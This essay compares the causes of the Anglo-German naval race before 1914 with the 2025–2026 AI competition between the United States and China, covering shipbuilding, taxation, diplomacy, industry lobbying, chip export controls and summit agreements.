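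Britain responded strongly to German building (its k was large), though historians disagree about when this began. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, points out that naval intelligence was already assessing the German danger at the start of the century. Bönker prefers a date well after 1906, which fits the building programs better, since intelligence assessments don't show that Britain was building ships in response. But in December 1907 the Admiralty was already using the German total to justify a small program.

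Germany did react to the kind of ship Britain built. Each side kept improving its designs, and Sandhaus finds that these improvements delayed four of the first 13 German dreadnoughts by more than a year. A count of ships therefore understates how much British decisions affected the German navy and its budget.

The building programs are strong evidence against the idea that two equally frightened countries pushed each other to build more ships. They do not show why Germany chose the numbers it did. The German government could have fixed them in advance to please a coalition at home, to put pressure on Britain, or to secure the navy office's future.

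If the British cabinet had stopped at four ships in 1909 and every other order had stayed the same, Britain would have had 38 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or ordered by March 1914, against Germany's 26. Germany would then have passed the two thirds of British strength that Tirpitz was aiming for. British restraint probably would not have slowed German building, because the German programs up to 1911 were already law and two years of smaller British programs had not persuaded Germany to slow down before.

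## Why Britain won and why talks did not end the race sooner

When war broke out in August 1914, Germany had 26 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, 58 per cent of Britain's 45. Tirpitz had wanted two thirds. Skold counts only ships that were still first-rate in a given year, and by that measure Germany exceeded Tirpitz's target in 1914, with 68 per cent of British strength. When Skold counts all large warships, including old ones, the figure is 44 per cent.

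The German fleet failed to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power, partly for financial reasons and partly for diplomatic ones.

### What each country spent

British naval estimates rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914. The table compares the two countries' efforts using Skold's figures.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending as a share of national product, 1898 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
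| Defence spending as a share of national product, 1913 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Navy's average share of defence spending | 57% (1903–14) | 27% (1899–1913) |
| Regular or peacetime army, 1898 | 184,853 | 585,453 |
| Regular or peacetime army, 1913 | 181,100 | 790,985 |
| National debt as a share of national product, 1898 | 33.6% | 6.8% |
| National debt as a share of national product, 1914 | 27.7% | 10.2% |

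Britain and Germany spent similar shares of their national product on defence, though Germany's share was usually smaller until 1913. But Britain spent more than half of its defence money on the navy, compared with about a quarter in Germany. On average, the British navy cost 1.75 per cent of national product in the decade before the war, and the German navy cost roughly 0.7 per cent during the race.

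Britain could concentrate on its navy because it was an island, and its army budget hardly grew between 1904 and 1914. Germany had France on one side and Russia on the other, and it added more than 200,000 men to its peacetime army while building the fleet.

By a rough calculation, Germany would have had to spend about 5 per cent of its national product on defence to match British naval spending while keeping its army, half as much again as Britain was spending. Skold's debt figures imply a German national product of about £2.2 billion in 1914, of which the navy cost about 1 per cent and the army about 2.7 per cent. The German economy could probably have borne the extra spending, but the government would have had to win political support for the taxes to fund it.

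Britain could also have borrowed heavily if Germany had built faster, because it reduced its national debt during the race, from £771 million in 1903 to £661 million in 1914. The German central government's debt doubled between 1898 and 1914. It was still small compared with Britain's, but this excludes the debts of the member states, which were larger.

Skold concludes that Germany challenged Britain without ever making the financial effort this required. Tirpitz recalled in his memoirs that the English were at first convinced Germany could not build a first-class fleet on its limited budget. They underestimated the fleet but were right to expect that money would be the difficulty.

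### Faster yards and fewer enemies

British yards usually finished a large warship in two to three years. German yards needed more than three, and Skold thinks that even in an emergency program they would have needed 35 months per ship. Britain could therefore start a ship some months after Germany did and still finish first, which made the low British orders before 1909 less dangerous than they looked. British yards also built more cheaply, so Britain could have built a larger fleet than Germany for the same money.

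Britain also kept building more powerful ships. The *Orion* class, begun in 1909, had 13.5-inch guns. The *Queen Elizabeth* class, begun in 1912, had 15-inch guns and burned oil instead of coal, which gave it a speed of 24 knots. No German capital ship in service in August 1914 had a gun larger than 12 inches. German designers put more weight into armour, which offset some of this disadvantage. But each increase in size raised the cost of Tirpitz's program.

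The agreements with Japan, France and Russia allowed the Admiralty to move existing ships closer to home. Fisher merged the overseas squadrons and brought battleships home from China and the Mediterranean. In 1912 Churchill brought back most of the battleships still in the Mediterranean and left the French fleet with the main responsibility there.

This made a large difference to the balance in the North Sea. In August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service, and Germany had 17. If hostile relations with France and Japan had forced Britain to keep seven of those ships overseas, Germany would have had 77 per cent of the remaining British strength, well above the two thirds that Tirpitz thought would make a British attack too risky.

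Britain gave up some freedom in return. From 1905 the British and French army staffs discussed how Britain might send troops to France, and by 1911 they had detailed plans. The naval arrangements went further, in Skold's view, because France had moved its fleet south and relied on Britain to protect its northern coast. Britain had not signed an alliance with France, but it could no longer promise Germany that it would stay out of a Franco-German war without endangering the arrangement that kept British battleships at home.

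### Two fights over taxes in 1909

In April 1909, a month after the naval scare, Lloyd George presented what became known as the People's Budget. He needed about £16 million for old-age pensions as well as battleships, and at first the pensions cost more. He raised income tax on larger incomes, added a super-tax on incomes above £5,000, increased death duties and proposed a tax on increases in land value.

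The House of Lords, dominated by landowners, rejected the budget in November by 350 votes to 75. The Unionists had demanded eight dreadnoughts that spring but wanted to pay for them with import duties. In the election that followed in January 1910, the Liberals lost more than a hundred seats but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords let the budget through in April. A 1911 law ended the Lords' power to block money bills. The dispute did not delay the ships, because Parliament had already approved the naval spending.

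Bönker takes the budget as a sign that Britain could raise whatever it needed to stay ahead, even if doing so caused a constitutional crisis. The budget was a useful signal to Germany, though much of the money was for pensions.

The German naval budget had meanwhile grown by 62 per cent in three years, to 419 million marks in 1909. The central government got its money from customs duties, taxes on goods, contributions from the member states and loans. The states kept the taxes on income and most property. Bülow asked the Reichstag for about 500 million marks (£25 million) a year in new revenue. He hoped to raise most of it from taxes on goods such as beer, spirits and tobacco, and about a fifth from taxes on property.

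The trouble came from Bülow's proposal to extend Germany's inheritance tax to spouses and children, who had been exempt. Landowners complained that a family could hide shares from the tax office but not a farm, and that heirs might have to borrow or sell land to pay. The Conservatives also did not want the Reichstag, for which all adult men could vote, to gain the power to tax estates. Their property was much safer with the Prussian parliament, where voting rights depended on how much tax a man paid.

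On 24 June 1909 the Conservatives, the Centre and the Polish deputies defeated the inheritance tax by eight votes. They then passed their own package, which raised taxes on consumers and put new charges on banking and business. The Centre had accepted the first Navy Law in 1898 on the condition that taxes on goods of mass consumption would not pay for it. Bülow resigned in July, partly because of the defeat. Wilhelm had already tired of him and, according to Skold, used the defeat as an excuse to let him go.

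### Whether the constitutions decided it

In a 1994 article quoted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, the British historian Niall Ferguson argued that Germany had the economic strength and militarist feeling to support a much stronger defence. He thought this weakness in how the central government raised money, and therefore domestic politics, prevented it. Ferguson regards these domestic obstacles as a root cause of the war, because Germany's generals came to want a war before their enemies grew stronger.

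Ferguson was writing about defence as a whole, and more about the army than the navy. His argument explains why Germany reached its limit so early in the naval race. But Germany might not have won even with a better tax system, because Britain was still paying off debt and could have answered a larger German program with a larger one of its own.

The political scientists David D'Lugo and Ronald Rogowski argued in a 1993 essay that Britain's constitution was better suited to the naval race than Germany's. The two disputes of 1909 are good evidence for this because they began so similarly. In each country, landowners accepted the battleships and then tried to stop a tax on their property. The British cabinet could appeal to the voters, and when it kept its majority, the Lords had to give way. A German chancellor could also call an election, but he did not lead a party that might win it, and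 the result would not have changed Prussia's conservative institutions.

Britain also benefited from voting on naval spending each year. The cabinet could order two ships one year and eight the next, while Germany had committed itself to a schedule drawn up before anyone knew what a dreadnought would cost.

Even with a better constitution, Germany would still have had France and Russia on its borders. Germany also raised direct taxes in 1913, when the government wanted them for the army. The Reichstag approved a one-time levy on larger fortunes, worth about a billion marks, and a lasting tax on increases in wealth. The second tax passed with Social Democratic votes, over Conservative opposition. German institutions made such taxes difficult, but the Reichstag could pass them when enough deputies thought the country faced a threat on land.

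### Landowners who would not pay

The vote of June 1909 fits poorly with Kehr's account, in which the fleet held industrialists and landowners together. Eleven years after the first Navy Law, the landowners' party helped to bring down a chancellor rather than accept a tax that would have paid for part of the fleet. That month, bankers, merchants and manufacturers also founded the Hansa League to resist the landowners' influence, although much of heavy industry soon left it.

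Kehr's defenders can answer that such a bargain was always likely to break down. In Snyder's theory of logrolling, each partner wants its own project and hopes that someone else will pay for it. For some years the German government could put off deciding who would pay by borrowing, but dreadnoughts made the fleet too expensive for that, and the partners fell out.

On this account there was still a coalition, but it was much weaker than the one Kehr described. The landowners put up with the fleet as long as it cost them little, much as Kardorff had explained in 1898. They did not try to end the program in 1909. German yards kept starting four capital ships a year until 1911, and the Reichstag passed another navy law in 1912.

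The quarrel over taxes did limit what Tirpitz could ask for in that law. Skold notes that Tirpitz had to drop a battle cruiser from his plans and accept two and three new ships in alternate years, instead of the three every year he had wanted. The split among his supporters therefore slowed the race, but only after a delay, and he could still get some of what he wanted.

### Talks before 1912

In August 1908 Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, accompanied King Edward VII on a visit to Wilhelm and brought up the pace of German shipbuilding. Wilhelm refused any concession. But Bülow was beginning to doubt the policy he had supported for ten years. Germany had hoped to play the other powers off against one another, but Britain was now on good terms with both France and Russia.

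Bülow wrote to ask Tirpitz whether Germany could face a British attack with confidence. Tirpitz had to admit that the fleet would still have no chance. Bülow then asked whether mines, submarines and coastal guns might protect Germany at a lower cost, an idea that several admirals supported. Tirpitz regarded it as heresy and persuaded the emperor to back him. A meeting of German civil and naval leaders in June 1909 did not settle the dispute.

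Tirpitz would consider an agreement if it fixed a ratio that left the German navy a chance in war and came with a political settlement in Germany's favour. But he made it hard for his own government to negotiate. According to Skold, he kept his early shipbuilding contracts secret even from Chancellor Bülow, so that Bülow could truthfully tell the British he knew nothing about them.

Bethmann took up the talks soon after replacing Bülow. For two years he offered a slower building rate in return for a British promise of neutrality. Grey thought Britain would gain nothing substantial, because Germany would still build the same fleet, only later. In October 1910 Tirpitz convinced Wilhelm that concessions would end in a fiasco.

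August Bebel, the Social Democratic leader, privately gave the British the opposite advice from Bethmann's, urging the Foreign Office to keep building warships. Bebel, whose party the German fleet was supposed to defeat at home, had concluded that only a stronger British fleet could restrain his government. Skold explains that he feared Wilhelm would lead Germany into war if Britain looked weak.

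### Haldane in Berlin

The mission of 1912 began with Albert Ballin, who ran Hamburg's largest shipping line, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born financier in London. After the Moroccan crisis of 1911, they helped to arrange direct talks between the two governments. The British cabinet sent Haldane, who had studied in Germany and spoke German well.

German leaders expected very different things from the visit. *Doomed to failure* (2014), a chapter from a biography of Wilhelm, describes how Bethmann told him on 10 January that an agreement could bring Germany a great colonial empire, made up of Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo, and would divide Britain, France and Russia. Wilhelm was delighted and thought that fear of his fleet had made the British negotiate. Tirpitz suspected a trick to defeat his next navy bill.

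Haldane met Bethmann at the British embassy on 8 February. He told the chancellor that Britain had no secret military treaties, but that Germany must not count on British neutrality if it attacked France. Britain could not let Germany take the French ports on the Channel, and it had treaty obligations to Belgium, Portugal and Japan. If Germany enlarged its fleet, Britain would lay down two ships for each additional German one. Bethmann replied that his admirals and generals were rather difficult.

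Haldane's statement about treaties was accurate, but he was secretary for war, and his department had been planning with the French army for six years. A German who knew about this planning would have been less reassured by his statement.

The next day Haldane spent almost three hours with Wilhelm and Tirpitz, without Bethmann. Tirpitz argued for the new program and wanted Britain to accept some limit on its building. He said the two-power standard was hard on Germany. Haldane would not accept a limit, so the three men considered an agreement that did not mention ships. Once it was signed, Wilhelm would announce that better relations with Britain allowed him to delay the new ships and spread them over a longer period.

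Wilhelm also gave Haldane a confidential copy of the navy bill. It was long and complicated, so Haldane put it in his pocket to take home. In a speech in Glasgow the same day, Churchill called the British navy a necessity and the German navy something of a luxury. Many Germans took this as an insult.

On 10 February Bethmann gave Haldane a draft treaty under which each country would promise not to join any combination directed against the other. If either became "entangled in a war", the other would observe at least a benevolent neutrality, meaning that it would stay out of the war but favour its partner. Existing treaties would remain valid, but neither country could make new ones that conflicted with the promise. Haldane said at once that Britain could not accept this. He suggested that each side promise only not to make an unprovoked attack or take part in plans for aggression.

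| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | Would delay the additional ships in the new bill but keep the existing Navy Law | Would not limit its own program, but would build less if Germany did |
| Europe | Wanted a promise of neutrality | Offered a promise not to attack without provocation |
| Colonies | Hoped for large gains, especially in central Africa | Would discuss African territory |

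*The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) explains that when the Admiralty read the bill, it found a much larger increase than it had expected. Wilhelm had offered to delay a few new battleships, but most of the bill concerned readiness, which would have affected the balance almost at once. The British therefore saw the concession as smaller than the Germans did.

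### Why Germany wanted neutrality

Bethmann cared more about keeping Britain out of the next European war than about ships. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its army planned to defeat France first. If Britain stayed out, Germany would have a better chance of a quick victory and could trade by sea. Even without a war, a British promise of neutrality would make France and Russia doubt Britain's support.

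For the same reasons, Grey could hardly promise neutrality. A Germany that had beaten France would dominate western Europe and could afford a much larger navy. A promise made to slow the naval race might therefore leave Britain facing a more dangerous fleet later.

The two governments spent several weeks looking for wording they could both accept. *German Diplomacy*, a news agency report in a New Zealand paper, summarized an account of these exchanges that a semi-official German newspaper published in 1915. Under one proposed wording, Britain would promise not to make an unprovoked attack on Germany or pursue an aggressive policy. Under the last German version, reported in Dominion's *Diplomacy of 1912* (1915), Britain would "naturally" remain neutral if war was "forced upon Germany". Grey declined because he feared it would harm Britain's friendships with other powers.

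The German government published this account during the war, partly to blame Britain for the failure. But its description of the British offer matches the British records. Langhorne calls the cabinet's text a very real concession and the closest Britain would come to neutrality. Bethmann rejected it on 18 March as "worthless to our purpose".

*Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, puts more of the blame on Britain. It points out that Bethmann gave up his demand for unconditional neutrality and was ready to make neutrality depend on who was the aggressor, but Britain still would not firmly assure Germany that it would stay out of a French war of revenge.

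Bethmann had moved a long way, and on paper the two positions were now quite close. Both would have left Britain free to resist a German attack on France. The difficulty was who would decide whether Germany had been attacked. In August 1914 Germany declared war on Russia and France and told its people that the war had been forced on it. Under the last German formula, Bethmann could have demanded British neutrality then. Grey did not know this in 1912, but he had to consider cases like it.

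### Tirpitz's veto and Bethmann's price

Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. He also thinks Tirpitz had an effective veto because of his direct access to the emperor. When Haldane discussed the ships in Berlin, the minister who most wanted an agreement was not in the room.

Yet removing Tirpitz probably would not have produced a treaty. Bethmann was willing to give up ships only in return for British neutrality, which Britain would have refused whoever ran the German navy office. Without Tirpitz, the two countries might have reached a smaller bargain, such as a British promise of no unprovoked attack in return for a weaker navy bill. But Bethmann called that promise worthless, which suggests he would not have given up much for it.

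The negotiations partly support the strategic reading, because the chancellor tried to exchange the fleet for a change in British policy, which makes sense only if he saw the fleet as a means of pressure on Britain. They do not support the idea that the two countries were building mainly out of fear of each other. Frightened governments should have valued a promise not to attack, but the German government hardly valued it.

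Tirpitz's conduct fits the institutional reading better than the domestic one. The bill's origins do give the domestic reading some support. After the Moroccan crisis, Tirpitz argued that a new navy bill would rally the Conservatives and the middle-class parties behind the government and weaken the Social Democrats, which is close to what Wehler and Berghahn would expect. But during the talks, Bethmann and Tirpitz argued about neutrality, ratios and the building rate, and neither seems to have treated the interests of landowners or steelmakers as the obstacle.

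### Churchill's naval holiday

On 18 March 1912, the day Bethmann rejected the British formula, Churchill told the Commons that Britain would keep 16 capital ships for every 10 German ones and would build more if Germany did. He then suggested that both countries take a holiday from building. If Germany started none of the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would not start the five it would otherwise need.

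The naval holiday would have made almost no difference to the balance. Counting by program year, Britain had ordered 37 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers up to March 1913 and Germany 23, a ratio of 1.61 to one. A year later, after the two countries had ordered eight more at over £2 million each, the ratio was 1.62 to one.

Wilhelm replied through Ballin that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Germany had sensible reasons to object. France and Russia would have gone on building, shipyards would have had to dismiss workers, and a year's pause would have preserved Germany's inferiority. Skold adds that the proposal covered only British yards and left the dominions free to build. Churchill was hoping for three ships from Canada. After Canada failed to approve them, he told the Commons in June 1913 how Britain would make up for the loss, and the German government protested.

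For Tirpitz, a holiday was dangerous even if the ratio stayed the same. He already feared that the Reichstag would get used to paying for two ships a year, and a holiday would have shown the deputies that they could manage without any. A holiday would have harmed a navy office concerned about its building rate far more than a government concerned about its strength relative to Britain, so the proposal distinguishes between the readings better than any other from these years.

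Churchill repeated the idea in March and October 1913. Langhorne quotes a British naval attaché in Berlin who thought the German government might have liked to save the money for social insurance. But the attaché reported that the navy's supporters were too strong, and that going back on the fleet's size or completion date was "practically a constitutional impossibility". He advised against raising the matter again because each new proposal helped those who wanted a larger fleet.

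Churchill seems to have wanted the holiday for more than propaganda, although Bönker regards it as purely that. It did help him in public, since he could tell Liberal critics of his budget that Germany had refused to stop. But in May 1914 he also suggested to Asquith and Grey that he talk to Tirpitz in person about a holiday, smaller ships and less secrecy. He would have had little reason to want a confidential discussion if he cared only about public effect. Grey feared that a meeting would cause a sensation, and it did not take place.

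### A slower race without a treaty

By then the naval question had become less urgent. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept Churchill's ratio of 16 to 10, which would give Germany 62.5 per cent of British strength, slightly below Tirpitz's old target. British Foreign Office officials were suspicious. Langhorne quotes Crowe and others who believed that friendly German gestures were meant to separate Britain from France and Russia.

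In March 1913 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, gave the British ambassador a different reason for avoiding negotiations. He said that Tirpitz's quiet handling of the estimates had taken the naval question out of the newspapers, and that Churchill's latest speech, though friendly, might start the argument again. Each side now knew roughly what the other would build, and a conference would have forced both to defend their numbers in public.

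Germany had also turned its new defence spending towards the army. Skold calculates that the navy received 66 per cent of the increase in German defence spending in 1911, 9 per cent in 1912 and 2 per cent in 1913. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 had weakened the position of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. The German government responded with two army bills, and total defence spending rose from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent of national product in one year.

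German building fell only with the drop already scheduled for 1912, rather than soon after 1909, which suggests that the parties' quarrel over taxes was not enough to slow the race. Tirpitz then failed to get back to a steady three capital ships a year. The quarrel had left little money to share, and the danger on land gave the army the better claim to it. A state can therefore give up a naval race for strategic reasons even if its parliament and tax system have forced it to choose.

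Neither country had given up its aims. Skold reports that Wilhelm wanted another navy law in 1914, although Epkenhans thinks the emperor's interest in the fleet was fading by then. Tirpitz told Wilhelm that Germany could not afford it. But the German economy was growing faster than Britain's, and Tirpitz expected to ask again when there was money for more ships.

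## Is the AI competition between the United States and China driven from home or by the rival?

In March 2026 technology executives and members of Congress met in Washington at the Hill and Valley Forum. The two groups have often disagreed about regulation, but Fortune (2026) reported that they agreed the AI race had become existential, and that China came up in nearly every session. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Donald Trump told reporters in September.

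Many people in Washington see the AI competition as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. They expect whichever country builds it first to dominate the rest. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how this winner-takes-all view took hold among policymakers and think tanks.

On Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, and David Edelman, a former White House official, both rejected the word "race" as too simple. Edelman said estimates of the American lead ranged from three to 18 months. He thought American officials mostly used the idea of a race to justify policies after the fact, which is close to what Kehr thought about foreign threats and the German fleet.

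### Who promoted the idea of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who, between 2017 and 2025, promoted the idea of an AI race with China. Liu presents much of the argument in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the idea through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, policy papers and lobbying campaigns. The article compares each speaker's warnings about China with what that speaker wanted from the government.

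In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed people in American defence and technology. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on facial recognition could make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, also used competition with China to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

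In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

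AI companies next tried to shape the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. In its advice on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that other large AI companies, including Anthropic, which has often supported regulation, also invoked national security in their replies. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. It matched much of what the companies wanted, though Trump had begun to remove AI rules on his first day in office and may have needed little persuading.

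The companies also spent money on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour AI and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". After the November 2026 congressional elections, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups that favour safety rules had done well.

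Liu gives strong evidence of who used the argument and what they asked for, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made, because examples of companies invoking China cannot show what they would have won without it. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the research institutes that shaped policy towards China under President Biden.

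### The safety order of May and June 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, because it was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The White House then drafted an executive order that would let companies voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order.

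On 21 May, Trump postponed the signing while executives were already travelling to Washington for it. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives much of the credit to David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice, and that a later government could make it compulsory. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the postponement, and one source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". PYMNTS noted that Musk denied pressing him.

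Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that it cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Both versions ruled out compulsory licences.

American policy therefore changed twice in twelve days, and reporters traced the changes to people in Washington. Trump cited China as his reason in May, but nobody has pointed to anything China did that week. Even a Chinese military newspaper explained the order largely by American politics. In it, Wang Daning (王大宁, 2026) mentions great-power competition, but also industry pressure, public protest and divisions among Republicans.

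This is some of the best evidence for the domestic reading. But the companies were on both sides, and the government did not always put the race first. Later in June the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their safeguards. Officials had to use export-control law, since there was no law on AI safety.

### Is there a bargain like Kehr's?

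American companies all describe China as a rival, but they want different policies.

| Company | What it has asked for | How it connects this with China |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell its chips abroad | America wins when other countries use its technology |
| OpenAI | More data centres, government use of AI, looser copyright rules | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI |
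| Meta, formerly Facebook, and a group it funds | Fewer state laws on AI | Different rules in every state would let China surge ahead |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger role for AI in the military | The country that brings AI into warfare fastest will win |

In Kehr's account, industrialists could get ships and landowners could get a tariff, so each group could gain from supporting the other. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, and Anthropic want opposite policies on chip exports. Neither company can reward the other for its support, because each would lose if the other got its way.

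Other demands in the table are compatible, and the Action Plan combined several of them. This looks a little like Snyder's logrolling, but Liu describes no case in which a company supported a policy it disliked in return for one it wanted. The companies seem to have asked the government for separate favours.

Personal connections are a better explanation than donations for whose version prevailed. Several of Trump's AI officials came from Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the circle around the investor Peter Thiel. Donations to Trump's inauguration explain less because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and other companies each gave $1 million.

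In September 2026 the companies' positions shifted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the leading companies to slow down together and called for negotiations with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, and that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Trump called the warnings a hoax, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the risks overblown.

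This counts against the view that AI developers are pushing the government into a race. Krupp, by contrast, never asked for fewer battleships. Sacks suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that AI companies would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging attack. Even if he was right about their motives, the developers now expected to gain from a slower pace, which the president refused.

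They had asked to slow down together because none wanted to do so alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival views on where the technology is going, quotes a critic who argues that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. Chan also describes a race among the American developers, which he thinks drives their spending on data centres. If so, the action-reaction pattern exists mostly inside one country, where a law could slow all the competitors without a treaty.

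### Export controls and Chinese chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The year before, a national commission under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had warned about China's plans and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. So the restrictions were partly a response to Chinese ambitions, though they came five years after China announced its aim of leading the world in AI.

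China responded by putting much more effort into making its own chips. Chan thinks no other country has ever tried to reproduce the entire chip industry at home, from the chemicals to the design software. He doubts that a single chip from Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, will match Nvidia's, but Huawei can connect its chips into larger clusters. Chinese developers have also worked on models that need less computing power. Chan thinks the controls are slowing China's AI companies now but may leave China with its own supply of chips later.

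The Chinese government already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway. Edelman thinks Xi Jinping would have called for domestic chips whatever America did. But he says we may never know whether Xi would have found enough support at home for such an expensive program if American restrictions had not strengthened the nationalists.

In August 2025 China was still adding to the pressure on American suppliers. It summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied. A commentary from an Australian university (UTS 2025) predicted that China would ban the chips from government purchasing and push harder for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect.

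The Chinese chip program is the clearest case of action and reaction in the AI competition. It is a response to American restrictions more than to the number or quality of American models. The naval race differed in this respect, because Britain never tried to stop Germany from buying the steel or guns for its ships.

American policy on chips has been less consistent. The Trump administration first moved away from Biden's approach, and by May 2026 it had authorized exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026). Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to build its own. But in November, just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened restrictions again.

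Biden's officials wanted to keep advanced chips from China, while Trump's officials at first wanted to sell it more of them, and both said their policy would beat China. China's progress had cast doubt on the controls, which could in principle explain the difference. But the timing fits at least as well with the change of government in Washington and the change in which companies were closest to it.

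### DeepSeek and distillation

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that surprised many Americans because it came close to the best American systems at a much lower cost. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own.

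R1 probably did not cause the revocation, since the model came out the same day and Trump could hardly have prepared a response so quickly. R1 may have had more influence on the Action Plan six months later, but the plan continued a policy already under way. In this case the rival's progress gave the government a new argument for something it had already decided to do, much as the German Navy League could use any British ship to argue for its own program.

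R1 might itself have been a response to American policy. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Scarce chips certainly gave DeepSeek a reason to be efficient, but DeepSeek also had less money than OpenAI, and any company in that position would have wanted a cheaper method even without the restrictions.

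On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distilling means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

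Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

If the American official is right, the usual argument against slowing down is weaker, because companies that advance mainly by copying the leader's models will slow down when the leader does and cannot overtake it by copying alone. The official's claim can therefore support tighter controls on access to American models while weakening the case for racing ahead with new ones. But if distillation is only one of several reasons China is catching up, China might keep doing so during an American pause.

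### Agreements that cost little

The two governments negotiated while these disputes continued. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

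Trump and Xi did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On the day of the summit, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the two leaders were also far apart on international rules.

A supporter of the domestic reading could say that the agreements succeeded because no company lost anything by them, while a supporter of the strategic reading could say that they succeeded because they didn't change the balance between the two countries. A better test would be an agreement to limit the training of new models, which would both cost the companies money and affect the balance, but neither government has offered one.

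### What China is aiming at

If China is not trying to reach AGI first, much of the American case for racing is mistaken. China's AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It aims to bring AI into many industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit China to any. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool useful in many industries more than a machine that equals human beings.

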